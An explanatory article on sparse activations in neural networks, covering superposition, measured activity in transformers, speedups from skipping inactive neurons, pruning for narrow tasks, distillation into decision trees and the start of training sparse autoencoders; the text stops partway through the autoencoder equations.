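# Sparse activations in neural networks and the extraction of simpler models

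## What sparse activations are, and what counts as a simpler model

A neural network is a function made of many small numerical units, called neurons, whose parameters are trained to perform a task. On any one input, most neurons may output zero or close to it, which is called activation sparsity. If only a few neurons matter for each input, it may be possible to work out what they compute and write it down as a short list of rules, a small tree or a small diagram. Replacing a trained model with a simpler one that gives nearly the same outputs is called distillation. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, listed sparse activation among the kinds of structure that a distillation algorithm might use, but left open whether any algorithm can.

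### Neurons, layers and activation vectors

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, and the neuron is active if its activation is not zero. Some other nonlinear functions give very small values where the ReLU gives exact zeros, so in practice "inactive" often means that the activation is negligible. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. The layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

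Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs) process each position separately. In a later paper by the same author, Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, writes the feed-forward block as

f(x) = A σ(Bx),

where x is the vector that arrives from the earlier layers, B has one row of weights per hidden neuron, σ is the nonlinear function, and A has one column per hidden neuron. The output is therefore a sum of columns of A, each multiplied by the activation of its neuron. A neuron at zero adds nothing on that input, and a computer that knew in advance which neurons would be at zero could skip their rows and columns altogether.

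### Four things called sparsity

The word "sparse" covers several different facts about a network, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A neural network has sparse activations when only a small fraction of its neurons are active on each input. In *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024), Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues call this sparsity dynamic because the set of active neurons changes from input to input. They cite measurements in which an input activates as few as 3% of the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers.

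Weight sparsity refers to zeros in the matrices A and B. The weights are fixed once training ends, so a zero weight is zero for every input and an engineer can remove it permanently.

A dead neuron is inactive on every input the network actually receives, so deleting it doesn't change the network's output on those inputs. The same neuron can be dead on one collection of texts and active on another.

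Feature sparsity means that an activation vector can be written as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, called a dictionary. The dictionary usually contains many more vectors than the layer has neurons. Boix-Adsera calls a source of vectors (m, k)-dictionary-sparse if every vector it produces is a weighted sum of at most k vectors from a dictionary of m, and notes that real activations fit this definition only approximately. If the dictionary consists of the neuron axes, feature sparsity is the same as activation sparsity. With any other dictionary the two can differ. For example, every neuron in a layer may be nonzero even though the activation vector is a sum of only two dictionary vectors.

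### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog. Trained networks often have many neurons that each respond to several unrelated features (called "polysemantic" neurons), and many features that appear as a pattern across neurons rather than in a single one. So researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, and a layer's activation vector as the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

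In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed an image network a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and found that the sum of the two activation vectors was close to the vector for a picture showing both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in activation space (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). This is a small sample, and showing that vectors add for pairs of objects is much weaker than showing that every feature is a direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

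A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, so a readout of one feature also picks up part of the others. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks and found that it appears when the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

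The smallest example shows why sparsity matters. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two independent features f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store both in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Then h is 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. Reading the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both are present, which happens with probability p². In that case they cancel and h is again 0. This readout recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are.

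Three features in a plane behave similarly when their directions are 120° apart. If one feature is present, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. If two are present equally, the readout identifies the correct two but gives each half its true value. If all three are present equally, their vectors sum to zero, which is also the result for an input with no features, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

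Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions still don't overlap and rotating back loses nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of directions, which must overlap while a single decoder still recovers every feature to a stated tolerance. Counting active neurons can also mislead, since a single feature in the rotated layer activates two neurons. In a real network the feature directions are unknown, and researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

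All this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which the literature states in two easily confused ways. In the version that Shi and colleagues use, the activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions. In Boix-Adserà's version, each property g in some chosen collection is a linear function of the network's representation φ(x), which is typically the activations of all its internal neurons in one long vector. That is, there is a vector of coefficients w, of bounded length, such that w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x. Two features packed into h = f₁ − f₂ satisfy the first version, but no linear function of h returns either of them. A later layer that computes ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) would largely fix this, which is one reason to include all layers in φ. The extraction theorems need the second version, with the chosen intermediate quantities as the properties g.

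### A sparse network with no spare parts

Having only a few neurons active on any input does not imply that most of the network is dispensable, as an example from Awasthi and colleagues shows. Their "index" networks come in all sizes, and the two-bit case is small enough to check by hand.

The input is six numbers, each +1 or −1: two address bits a₁ and a₂, and four data bits d₁ to d₄. The address selects one data bit, and the network outputs 1 if that bit is +1 and 0 if it is −1. The network has one hidden ReLU neuron for each of the four addresses. Each neuron's weights on the address bits equal its address, its weight on the data bit that address selects is ½, its other weights are 0, and its bias is −3/2. The output is the sum of the four activations.

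The table gives the weights and each neuron's sum before the ReLU on two inputs, P and Q. Both inputs have data bits (−1, +1, +1, −1). P has address (+1, −1), which selects d₃ = +1. Q has address (+1, +1), which selects d₄ = −1.

| Weights on (a₁, a₂) | Data bit with weight ½ | Bias | Sum on P | Sum on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | d₁ | −3/2 | −2 | −4 |
| (−1, +1) | d₂ | −3/2 | −3 | −1 |
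| (+1, −1) | d₃ | −3/2 | 1 | −1 |
| (+1, +1) | d₄ | −3/2 | −2 | 0 |

On P the third neuron's sum is 2 + ½ − 3/2 = 1, the ReLU sets the other neurons to zero, and the output is 1. On Q the fourth neuron's sum is 2 − ½ − 3/2 = 0, no neuron is active, and the output is 0. Both outputs are correct. In general, a matching address contributes 2 to a neuron's sum, while a mismatch contributes at most 0 and leaves the sum at −1 or below, so at most one neuron is active on any input.

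Yet every neuron is necessary. Each neuron is active on eight of the 64 possible inputs, and deleting it turns the correct output of 1 into a 0 on exactly those eight. Half the weights in this example are zero, but Awasthi and colleagues also construct a sparsely active network whose weight vectors are not sparse, and they say it is unclear in general whether such networks have equivalents with fewer neurons.

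### Distillation, fidelity and the target classes

Distillation is another way to simplify a model. Unlike deletion, it allows the replacement to have a completely different form, provided its outputs match. Boix-Adserà measures the mismatch between a source model f and a candidate g as the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) when x comes from a given distribution of inputs. Fidelity is one minus that probability. His formal version of the task, PAC-distillation, requires a small mismatch with high probability, given the source model and sample inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the index network with one neuron deleted has a fidelity of 56/64, or 87.5%.

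Fidelity measures agreement with the source model, not with the truth, so a perfect copy reproduces the source's mistakes. Fidelity also depends on the input distribution. If the address were always (+1, +1), three of the four neurons would be dead, and the rule "report d₄" would have a fidelity of 100%.

The other choice is the target class, the family of simple models from which the replacement must come. A sparse linear classifier takes a weighted sum of a few inputs or features and compares it with a threshold. No linear classifier on the six bits computes the index function. In a linear classifier, switching a₁ from −1 to +1 moves the sum in the same direction whatever the data bits are, but in the index function that switch turns the output on for some data and off for others.

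A junta is a function that depends on only k of its inputs, so one can describe it by naming those inputs and giving a truth table with 2ᵏ rows. The index function depends on all six bits, so describing it as a junta saves nothing either.

A decision tree tests one variable at a time, branches on the answer, and ends in a leaf labelled 0 or 1. A small tree can compute the index function by testing a₁, then a₂, then the data bit they select. This tree has depth 3 and eight leaves, and it reads only three of the six bits on any input. Its four leaves labelled 1 correspond one for one to the network's four neurons, since each neuron is active exactly when the input reaches its leaf. The network can't be pruned, but it can be translated into a short, readable tree whose paths match its sparse activity. Someone designed this network by hand, however, and whether training produces networks with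 anything like this correspondence is an empirical question.

"Circuit" has two meanings. In computer science, it is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates in which one gate's output can feed many others. Boix-Adserà calls shallow circuits of this kind a natural next target after trees. In interpretability research, a circuit is a small graph of a trained network's components or features, and the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour.

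The choice of model class can decide whether a simple model exists. Le and Weber (2026) prove in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* that no decision tree of polynomial size can determine whether a path of at most two edges joins two given vertices of a graph. A logical circuit for the same problem needs little more than one AND gate per possible middle vertex and an OR gate to combine them. So a failed search for a small tree is weak evidence that the source model is complicated.

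People want simpler models partly to save money, since a small model costs less to run. They also want to inspect them: a person can read a short decision tree from top to bottom, which nobody can do with a matrix of weights. Simpler models also make verification easier, because one can check that a tree never produces some output under some condition by going through its leaves, which together cover every possible input. The result carries over to the source model only on inputs where the two agree, so at 99% fidelity the proof does not apply to 1% of the distribution.

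A model can take less computation to run and still be hard to understand. Boix-Adsera approximates feed-forward blocks with mixtures of experts, which are collections of small blocks, only a few of which run on each input. This reduces the computation per input, but some of his mixtures contain 100,000 experts, which is probably too many for anyone to read through.

### Where the question comes from

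Boix-Adserà's main algorithm relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If a network implicitly computes a small decision tree, and the tree's intermediate steps are linear functions of the network's activations, the algorithm recovers an explicit tree efficiently. At the end of the paper he suggests, without giving an algorithm or theorem, that other structure in trained networks might serve the same purpose, such as low-rank weights, attention patterns and "internal sparse activation structure".

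Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights using a few examples at a time. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues argue that large adjustments add a kind of noise that drives the network towards solutions where only a few distinct features are active on each input. They also observe that many compression methods depend on hidden structure of this general kind, but they do not show how to turn it into a smaller model.

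Boix-Adserà also considers sparsity in the simpler model being extracted. He thinks small trees and circuits are almost certainly insufficient for a large language model, which memorizes too much to fit in them. One alternative he suggests is a large memory bank combined with a circuit with sparse activation patterns, so that only a bounded number of concepts is active in any sentence.

There is reason to hope for a simpler model, because a feed-forward block is a single linear map plus a constant on all inputs that share the same set of active ReLU neurons, and that is about as explicit as a model gets. But the number of possible sets can be enormous. The index network has only five, one for each neuron plus the empty set, while a layer of 1,000 neurons with 30 active at a time has more than 10⁵⁷. A real network may use only a tiny fraction of these, or may treat most of them alike, but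 that would be a further regularity beyond sparsity, and an extraction algorithm would have to find it. Awasthi and colleagues prove that sparse activity helps with a related problem, learning such a network from labelled examples, but this is different from extracting a simpler model from an existing network.

The first step is to measure how many neurons are active on typical inputs. Neurons may be the wrong units, so the next step is to look for features and test whether they are really features of the network. It makes sense to build the tree, small classifier or circuit only after that. The last step is to compare its outputs with the source model's on the inputs it is meant to handle.

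## Measuring how many neurons are active

To measure activation sparsity in a ReLU network, researchers run the network on a sample of inputs, record a layer's activation vector for each, and calculate the share of entries that are not zero. In a language model, they do this for each token (a word or a piece of one). The baseline for comparison is 50%. With random initial weights, the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs is negative about as often as it is positive, so the ReLU zeroes about half the entries before training begins.

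### The lazy neuron experiments

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) measures the share of active neurons in two transformers, the language model T5 and the image classifier ViT. T5-Base has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. By the end of training, an average of about 3% of them, or roughly 90 neurons, are active on each token. The densest layer averages 12.0% and the sparsest 1.1%. The figure for ViT-B/16 is 6.3%. Nothing in the training objective rewards inactivity. T5's percentages are almost the same on new text as on the training text. ViT normally uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so that inactive neurons would output exactly zero. This lowered ViT's accuracy from 47.78% to 47.58%.

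Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron in the first encoder layer of T5-Base was active over 409,600 tokens, and found that none was dead, meaning never active. They checked because an average of 3% could also arise if 3% of the neurons were always active and the rest were dead, and then the network would be trivial to shrink. A few neurons were active on about half the tokens, and about 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth of them. The least active neuron was active on 0.001% of the tokens, or about four, so it would probably have seemed dead in a sample a tenth as large.

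Larger models activate a smaller percentage of their neurons. When Li and colleagues varied the depth of T5, fewer than 1% of neurons were active in many middle layers of the 32-layer version. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage, but it raised the number of active neurons. That number matters more than the percentage for writing down what the network does on an input, so by that measure wider networks are harder to describe.

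Li and colleagues tested whether low activity comes from the network finding compact structure in its data by training ViT on data with the structure removed. In one set of runs they replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels in ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) with random ones, and in another run they replaced every image with random pixels. Fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active even when all the labels or all the images were random. In a last run they drew a new random image and label for every training example, so that the model never saw the same pair twice. Activity in the middle layers then rose to between 10% and 20%, still far below 50%.

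The runs with random labels matter most for extraction. No rule connects the images to these labels, so a network can only learn them case by case, and there is no reason to expect a short description of what it learns. Its activations are still sparse. The run with endless fresh data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best prediction there is the same for every image, and a network that computes a constant is about as simple as a network can be. Still, the random-label runs are enough to show that a low count of active neurons doesn't by itself indicate simple learned structure.

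### Models without exact zeros

Most current language models use gated feed-forward blocks, for which the count of zeros is useless. A gated block computes

FFN(x) = W_d (u ⊙ g), with u = W_u x and g = σ(W_g x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. There are four vectors whose sparsity one might measure: the input x, the up-projection u, the gate g and the intermediate vector u ⊙ g, whose entries play the part of the neurons' activations. The function σ is usually GELU or SiLU, which is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = −5 the SiLU gives about −0.03 where the ReLU gives 0.

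*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) measures how many entries of an activation vector a model doesn't need. Its top-p rule keeps the entries of largest magnitude until their absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total, and sets the others to zero. For example, the absolute values in the vector (4, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) sum to 10, so at p = 0.8 those of the kept entries must sum to at least 8. The first three reach exactly 8, so the other five entries become zero, a sparsity of 62.5%. At p = 0.9, five entries stay and the sparsity is 37.5%.

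To choose p, Szatkowski and colleagues apply the rule with the same p in every layer, without retraining, and measure the model's accuracy on nine tasks such as trivia questions and sentence completion. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives it in percent for pretrained models. The column "input and intermediate" is for zeroing entries of both vectors at once.

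| Model | Intermediate | Gate | Input | Up-projection | Input and intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 23 | 29 | 33 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59 | 29 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 53 | 51 | 42 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 26 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 28 | 37 | 31 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47 | 17 | 42 | 29 | 37 |
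| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50 | 26 | 40 | 36 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71 | 40 | 39 | 43 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61 | 37 | 48 | 43 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72 | 48 | 47 | 52 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 40 | 54 | 52 | 59 |

The intermediate vector tolerates the most zeroing in every model, which makes sense because each of its entries is a product, and a product is small whenever either factor is. Critical sparsity tends to increase with model size, but Qwen2.5 3B tolerates more zeroing than the 7B and 32B models. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute such irregularities to uneven scaling of width and depth.

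These numbers correspond to far more than 3% activity. At their critical sparsities, Gemma 3 27B keeps about 5,600 of the 21,504 intermediate entries in each layer, and the 1B model keeps about 3,400 of 6,912. As Li and colleagues found with wide T5 models, the wider model keeps a smaller percentage of its entries but a larger number of them.

Later training changes the figures too. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, raised the figure for the intermediate vector in Gemma 3 27B from 74% to 84%, but in the Qwen2.5 family it raised some values and lowered others. The figures also depend on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words over several passes, critical sparsity ranged from 51% on one task to 83% on another with the same method of zeroing entries. In a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts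 per layer, Szatkowski and colleagues found that activations inside the individual experts were sparse as well.

They regard their values as lower bounds, since a rule tuned to each layer might zero more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in *Prox*, keeping the 30% of intermediate entries with the largest magnitudes. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, rose by less than 3% for most of the models they tried.

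All of these measurements have a limitation for extraction, because a model can keep 99% of its accuracy without having 99% fidelity. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 693 after entries are zeroed, which is 99% of the original accuracy. It may have lost 50 correct answers and gained 43 others. Then at least 93 answers have changed, so fidelity is at most 90.7%. Critical sparsity measures what fraction of entries can be zeroed while the model stays about as accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model still computes the same function.

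### Putting the zeros back

Another way to get a clean count is to replace the SiLU with a ReLU. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) compares language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters trained in several ways. In the smaller model, 0.0002% of the gate values were exactly zero with SiLU, compared with 94.8% with a ReLU used from the start. The ReLU model was somewhat worse, with an average benchmark score of 0.441 against 0.454. Its high sparsity was also partly spurious, because a large fraction of its neurons had incoming weights close to zero. These neurons were dead and could have been deleted.

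When a model was trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training, 79.9% of its activations were zero, but it was not competitive. Lomeli and colleagues got a better model by choosing randomly between SiLU and ReLU for negative inputs before the switch. After the switch, 88.5% of this model's activations were zero, its score was 0.451, and no dead neurons remained.

Models with the same layer sizes and the same kind of training data can have anywhere from almost no zero activations to 95% zeros, while their scores differ by about 3%. The number of zeros depends heavily on the activation function, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of how complicated the learned function is.

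### Why training makes activations sparse

Li and colleagues give a short argument about the start of training. Write the network as f(x) = Vσ(p), where p holds the sums that enter the last ReLU layer σ, and V is the random initial output matrix with a column vᵢ for each neuron. With the squared error ½‖f(x) − y‖² as the loss, the derivative with respect to a positive sum pᵢ is

⟨vᵢ, f(x) − y⟩ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ(pⱼ)⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ − ⟨vᵢ, y⟩.

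When we average over the random choice of V, the last two terms vanish because the columns have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other, and the label y does not depend on them. The remaining term, pᵢ times the average of ‖vᵢ‖², is positive, so gradient descent lowers pᵢ. An active neuron in an untrained network adds a random vector to the output, and reducing its contribution lowers the error on average.

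The argument works for any labels, which fits the random-label experiments, and Li and colleagues prove the same for the cross-entropy loss that classifiers use. But it covers only initialization, because after the first updates V depends on the labels and the averaging is no longer valid. Li and colleagues observe, but do not prove, that the share of active neurons in T5 keeps falling for a while and then levels off.

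Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose work Boix-Adserà cites, study a later phase of training. When the step size of SGD (how far each update moves the weights) is large, the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the training loss stops falling. They prove this for a model with a single parameter. They also prove that SGD is equivalent to gradient descent on the full dataset with noise added to the labels, and that this noise increases with the loss, so it stays strong while the loss stays high.

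This noise disturbs each parameter in proportion to the parameter's effect on the outputs. Such multiplicative noise tends to shrink the quantities it acts on. If a quantity grows or falls by half at each step, with equal probability, its average stays constant, but its typical value decays because one step up and one step down leave only 75% of it. The gradient maintains whatever the model needs to fit the data, and the rest can decay towards zero.

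Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2022) had already proved that, under certain assumptions, similar noise leads to a sparse solution in diagonal linear networks, which are weighted sums of the inputs where each weight is a product of two parameters. Andriushchenko and colleagues only conjecture a similar effect for ReLU networks. In their experiments with DenseNets, a family of image classifiers, 50–60% of the features near the output were active after training with small steps, against 10–20% with large ones. They count each group of highly correlated neurons as one feature, so these percentages are not comparable with those for T5. They also don't establish whether the sparser features cause the lower test error that came with them. Large SGD steps can't be the only cause of sparsity, because Li and colleagues found it with different optimizers.

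Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation of activation sparsity through flat minima and adversarial robustness. Flat minima are solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and adversarial robustness is stability under small input changes chosen to cause errors. A network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x), shows the connection with flatness. The derivative of the output with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx if neuron j is active and zero if it is inactive. Small changes to an inactive neuron's incoming weights therefore do not change the output, and the fewer inputs a neuron is active on, the flatter the loss tends to be in the directions of those weights.

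This elementary argument explains how sparsity can lead to flatness. Explaining why sparsity emerges requires showing that flatness leads to sparsity, but flatness alone is not enough, since small outgoing weights aⱼ would also make the loss flat. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that researchers disagree about how to measure flatness, and that gradient descent without the noise can reach flat solutions that perform badly on new data.

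### Skipping inactive neurons

The obvious way to exploit sparsity is to skip the inactive neurons. Researchers report gains far smaller than the speedup of about 33 times that this would give a feed-forward block with 3% of its neurons active.

A program can skip inactive neurons only after identifying them. In an ordinary ReLU block, this requires computing the first matrix product, which is half the work. Only the second product can then be reduced, so at 3% activity the computation falls by slightly less than half, from 2 units to 1.03. Li and colleagues tried this with a modified T5 that keeps only the k largest activations in each block. Setting k to 64 was enough to nearly match an ordinary T5. In the 11-billion-parameter version, the time per token on a single chip fell by about 10%. They suggest using approximate nearest-neighbour search to find the active neurons without the full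 first product, but did not test how this would affect the model.

In a gated block, computing the gate takes a third of the work, so methods that choose neurons by their gate values can make the block at most three times faster. Gemma 3 27B has a critical gate sparsity of 53%, which limits the speedup to about 1.5-fold. The intermediate vector is sparser, but computing it takes over two thirds of the work.

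Several methods therefore predict which neurons will be active instead of computing all the activations. Szatkowski and colleagues place MoEfication (2021) and Deja Vu (2023) in this group. These methods train a small auxiliary network to predict from a block's input which neurons will matter. MoEfication does this for groups of neurons, which turns a trained block into a mixture of experts. The predictor must use little compute and needs training data, and the output is slightly wrong whenever the predictor leaves out a neuron that mattered.

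Prox, a 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, chooses neurons without a trained predictor. The choice requires only the ranking of the intermediate entries, not their exact values, so Prox first computes a rough version of the intermediate vector, using only the larger input entries and copies of the weights compressed to 4 bits. It then computes the top-ranked neurons exactly, with the original weights. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the neurons chosen from a rough vector overlapped by 82% on average with those that the exact values would have selected. When Liu and colleagues skipped the exact computation and passed the rough values on directly, the benchmark average for Qwen3-8B dropped by a further 24.3 points at the highest sparsity.

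Liu and colleagues test Prox at up to 70% sparsity, by which they mean that the feed-forward blocks do 30% of their original work, including the rough first stage. At 70%, Prox generates text up to 1.99 times as fast as the full model, on one GPU serving one user. Accuracy falls from 77.9 to 74.8 for Qwen3-14B, from 76.1 to 68.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.1 to 58.7 for Qwen3-4B, though Liu and colleagues describe Prox's accuracy loss as minimal. Eight of the ten models meet the 99% criterion of Szatkowski and colleagues at 40% sparsity, two at 50% and none at 70%. TEAL, an earlier method that also needs no training, is about as fast but loses more accuracy at high sparsity.

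The rest of the transformer also limits the speedup. With the dimensions that Liu and colleagues give for Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward layers hold about 78% of the weights in each transformer block, and attention holds nearly all the others. When a model generates text for a single user, it spends most of the time reading weights from memory. If time is proportional to the weights read, removing the feed-forward work entirely would speed up each block by a factor of 4.6. The factor would be about 4 at 3% activity and about 2.2 at 70% sparsity, slightly above the 1.99 that Liu and colleagues measured. Most of the gap between 33 and 2 therefore comes from weights that must still be read, and better engineering would not close it.

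Engineering accounts for some of this. The active neurons are scattered through the weight matrices and change with every token, a pattern GPUs handle poorly. Lomeli and colleagues report a 1.65-fold speedup at 90% sparsity on a single CPU core, but they apply the figure to the total time per token in one place and to the feed-forward part alone in another. They also note that balancing the load is hard on GPUs.

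Serving many users at once further reduces the gains from sparsity. If each token activated 3% of a layer's neurons independently of the others, a batch of 32 tokens would need 62% of the layer. In their survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that gains from sparsity are hard to quantify or guarantee. Szatkowski and colleagues put the effective speed-up at 1.3 to 1.5 times, before Prox. They point out that speculative decoding, in which a cheap procedure drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together, reaches up to 4 times without changing the output.

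### Cheaper to run, but no simpler

Even a perfect skipping method would not give a simpler model in the sense that matters for extraction, because the full description of what the computer does would get longer. Every weight has to stay available, since the next token may need it, and the method adds something that decides which weights to use. Prox, for example, needs about 12% more storage than the model it speeds up.

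Sparsity shortens the description of how a network processes a single input, because the description can list the active neurons and ignore the others. The list has at most one entry in the two-bit index network, but in T5-Base it would have about 1,000 per token, over the twelve feed-forward layers that the token passes through. That list is too long for anyone to understand well, and the next token has a different one. Skipping methods aren't designed to find patterns in how the lists vary, because skipping only requires each list to be approximately right.

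### Deleting neurons for a narrow task

If a model has to handle only one kind of input, any ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all of those inputs can be removed. For example, a language model used only to sort English invoices may not need neurons that respond only to French poetry or computer code.

On broad data, few neurons are inactive enough to delete. In the T5-Base layer that Li and colleagues examined, 99% of the neurons were active on more than 1% of tokens, which leaves about 31 that were active less often. If a neuron were active on 1% of tokens, independently from token to token, it would be active at least once in 99% of 512-token texts. In practice activations probably cluster, which would lower that share, but a neuron that is active on few tokens can still matter in many texts.

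How much narrower the inputs must be is an empirical question that cannot be settled with figures for critical sparsity. Those figures measure how many neurons a task needs on each token, but deleting neurons requires knowing whether the same ones are needed every time. Some evidence comes from single texts. Szatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which the set of important neurons stays fairly stable once an ordinary language model has processed its prompt. In LLaDA-8B, however, they found that the set quickly drifts away from the one in the first pass, even though the model is processing the same text throughout.

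In a ReLU network, we can bound how often deleting rarely active neurons changes the output. We choose the neurons to delete using one sample of task inputs, then test them on a fresh sample of 3,000. If none of them is active on any fresh input, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the task's inputs activate any of them, because a higher rate would have shown up in the fresh sample at least 95% of the time. On inputs that activate none of them, the smaller network computes exactly the same output, so its fidelity is at least 99.9%. The fresh sample is necessary because we chose the neurons for being inactive on the first one.

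The same reasoning fails in a gated model, because every neuron contributes a little on every input. Instead, one has to delete the neurons with small contributions and measure how much the outputs change. Either method leaves a smaller network, but each of its neurons may still respond to several unrelated features.

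## Training a sparse autoencoder to find features

A smaller network isn't much easier to understand if its neurons have no clear meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rule that starts with "if this neuron is active" would treat all four alike, so a decision tree made of such rules would be hard to read even with only a few branches. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the neurons with a longer list of units, called latents, in the hope that each has a single meaning.

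### Why neurons are often the wrong unit

Activation sparsity alone did not solve this problem when Bricken and colleagues tested it. They trained networks in which few neurons could be active at once, to see whether each neuron would then represent one feature. Allowing only one active neuron at a time eliminated superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated inputs.

Training can favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Suppose that inputs come in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token, and that the model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but has to split its prediction among three tokens for the other inputs,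 so the loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always narrows the answer to two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Even the sparsest possible activity therefore doesn't make neurons readable, which is a problem for any extraction method that uses them as its units.

The alternative is to leave the trained network unchanged and look for meaningful directions in its activation space. This worked for word vectors long before anyone tried it on large language models. Klindt and colleagues review experiments in which people saw a group of words that score highly on the same dimension, plus one that doesn't, and had to pick out the intruder. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues raised the precision of these judgments from 46% to 92% by replacing the original dimensions with a sparse code. Faruqui and colleagues got a smaller improvement in 2015, from 57% to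 71%.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives a reason to expect sparse codes in language models. Superposition works only when few features are present at once, so a network that uses it should have a set of directions from which each activation vector can be formed by adding just a few. Sparse dictionary learning is the search for such a set.

### From activations to a dictionary

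To train an SAE, researchers first choose a layer and a site within it. In a transformer, each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later blocks take as input. Researchers can train the SAE on this running total, on the output of a single block alone, or on the activations of the neurons inside a feed-forward block.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the 512 feed-forward neurons in a one-layer transformer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained theirs on the residual stream, three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialized in predicting the next token.

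The next step is to run the network on a large amount of text and record the activation vector at each token. The network's weights stay fixed. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion vectors and found that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest SAE on GPT-4. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 5 to 9 billion tokens of educational web text for each of three Qwen3 models. The choice of text matters because an SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. The length of each passage matters too. Gao and colleagues fed their models only 64 tokens at a time and suspect that this was too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear.

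The researcher then sets the number of latents n, also called the dictionary width, which is usually several times the length d of the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 (the number of neurons) to 131,072 (256 times as many).

The SAE itself has two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a vector z of n latent activations, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

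z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

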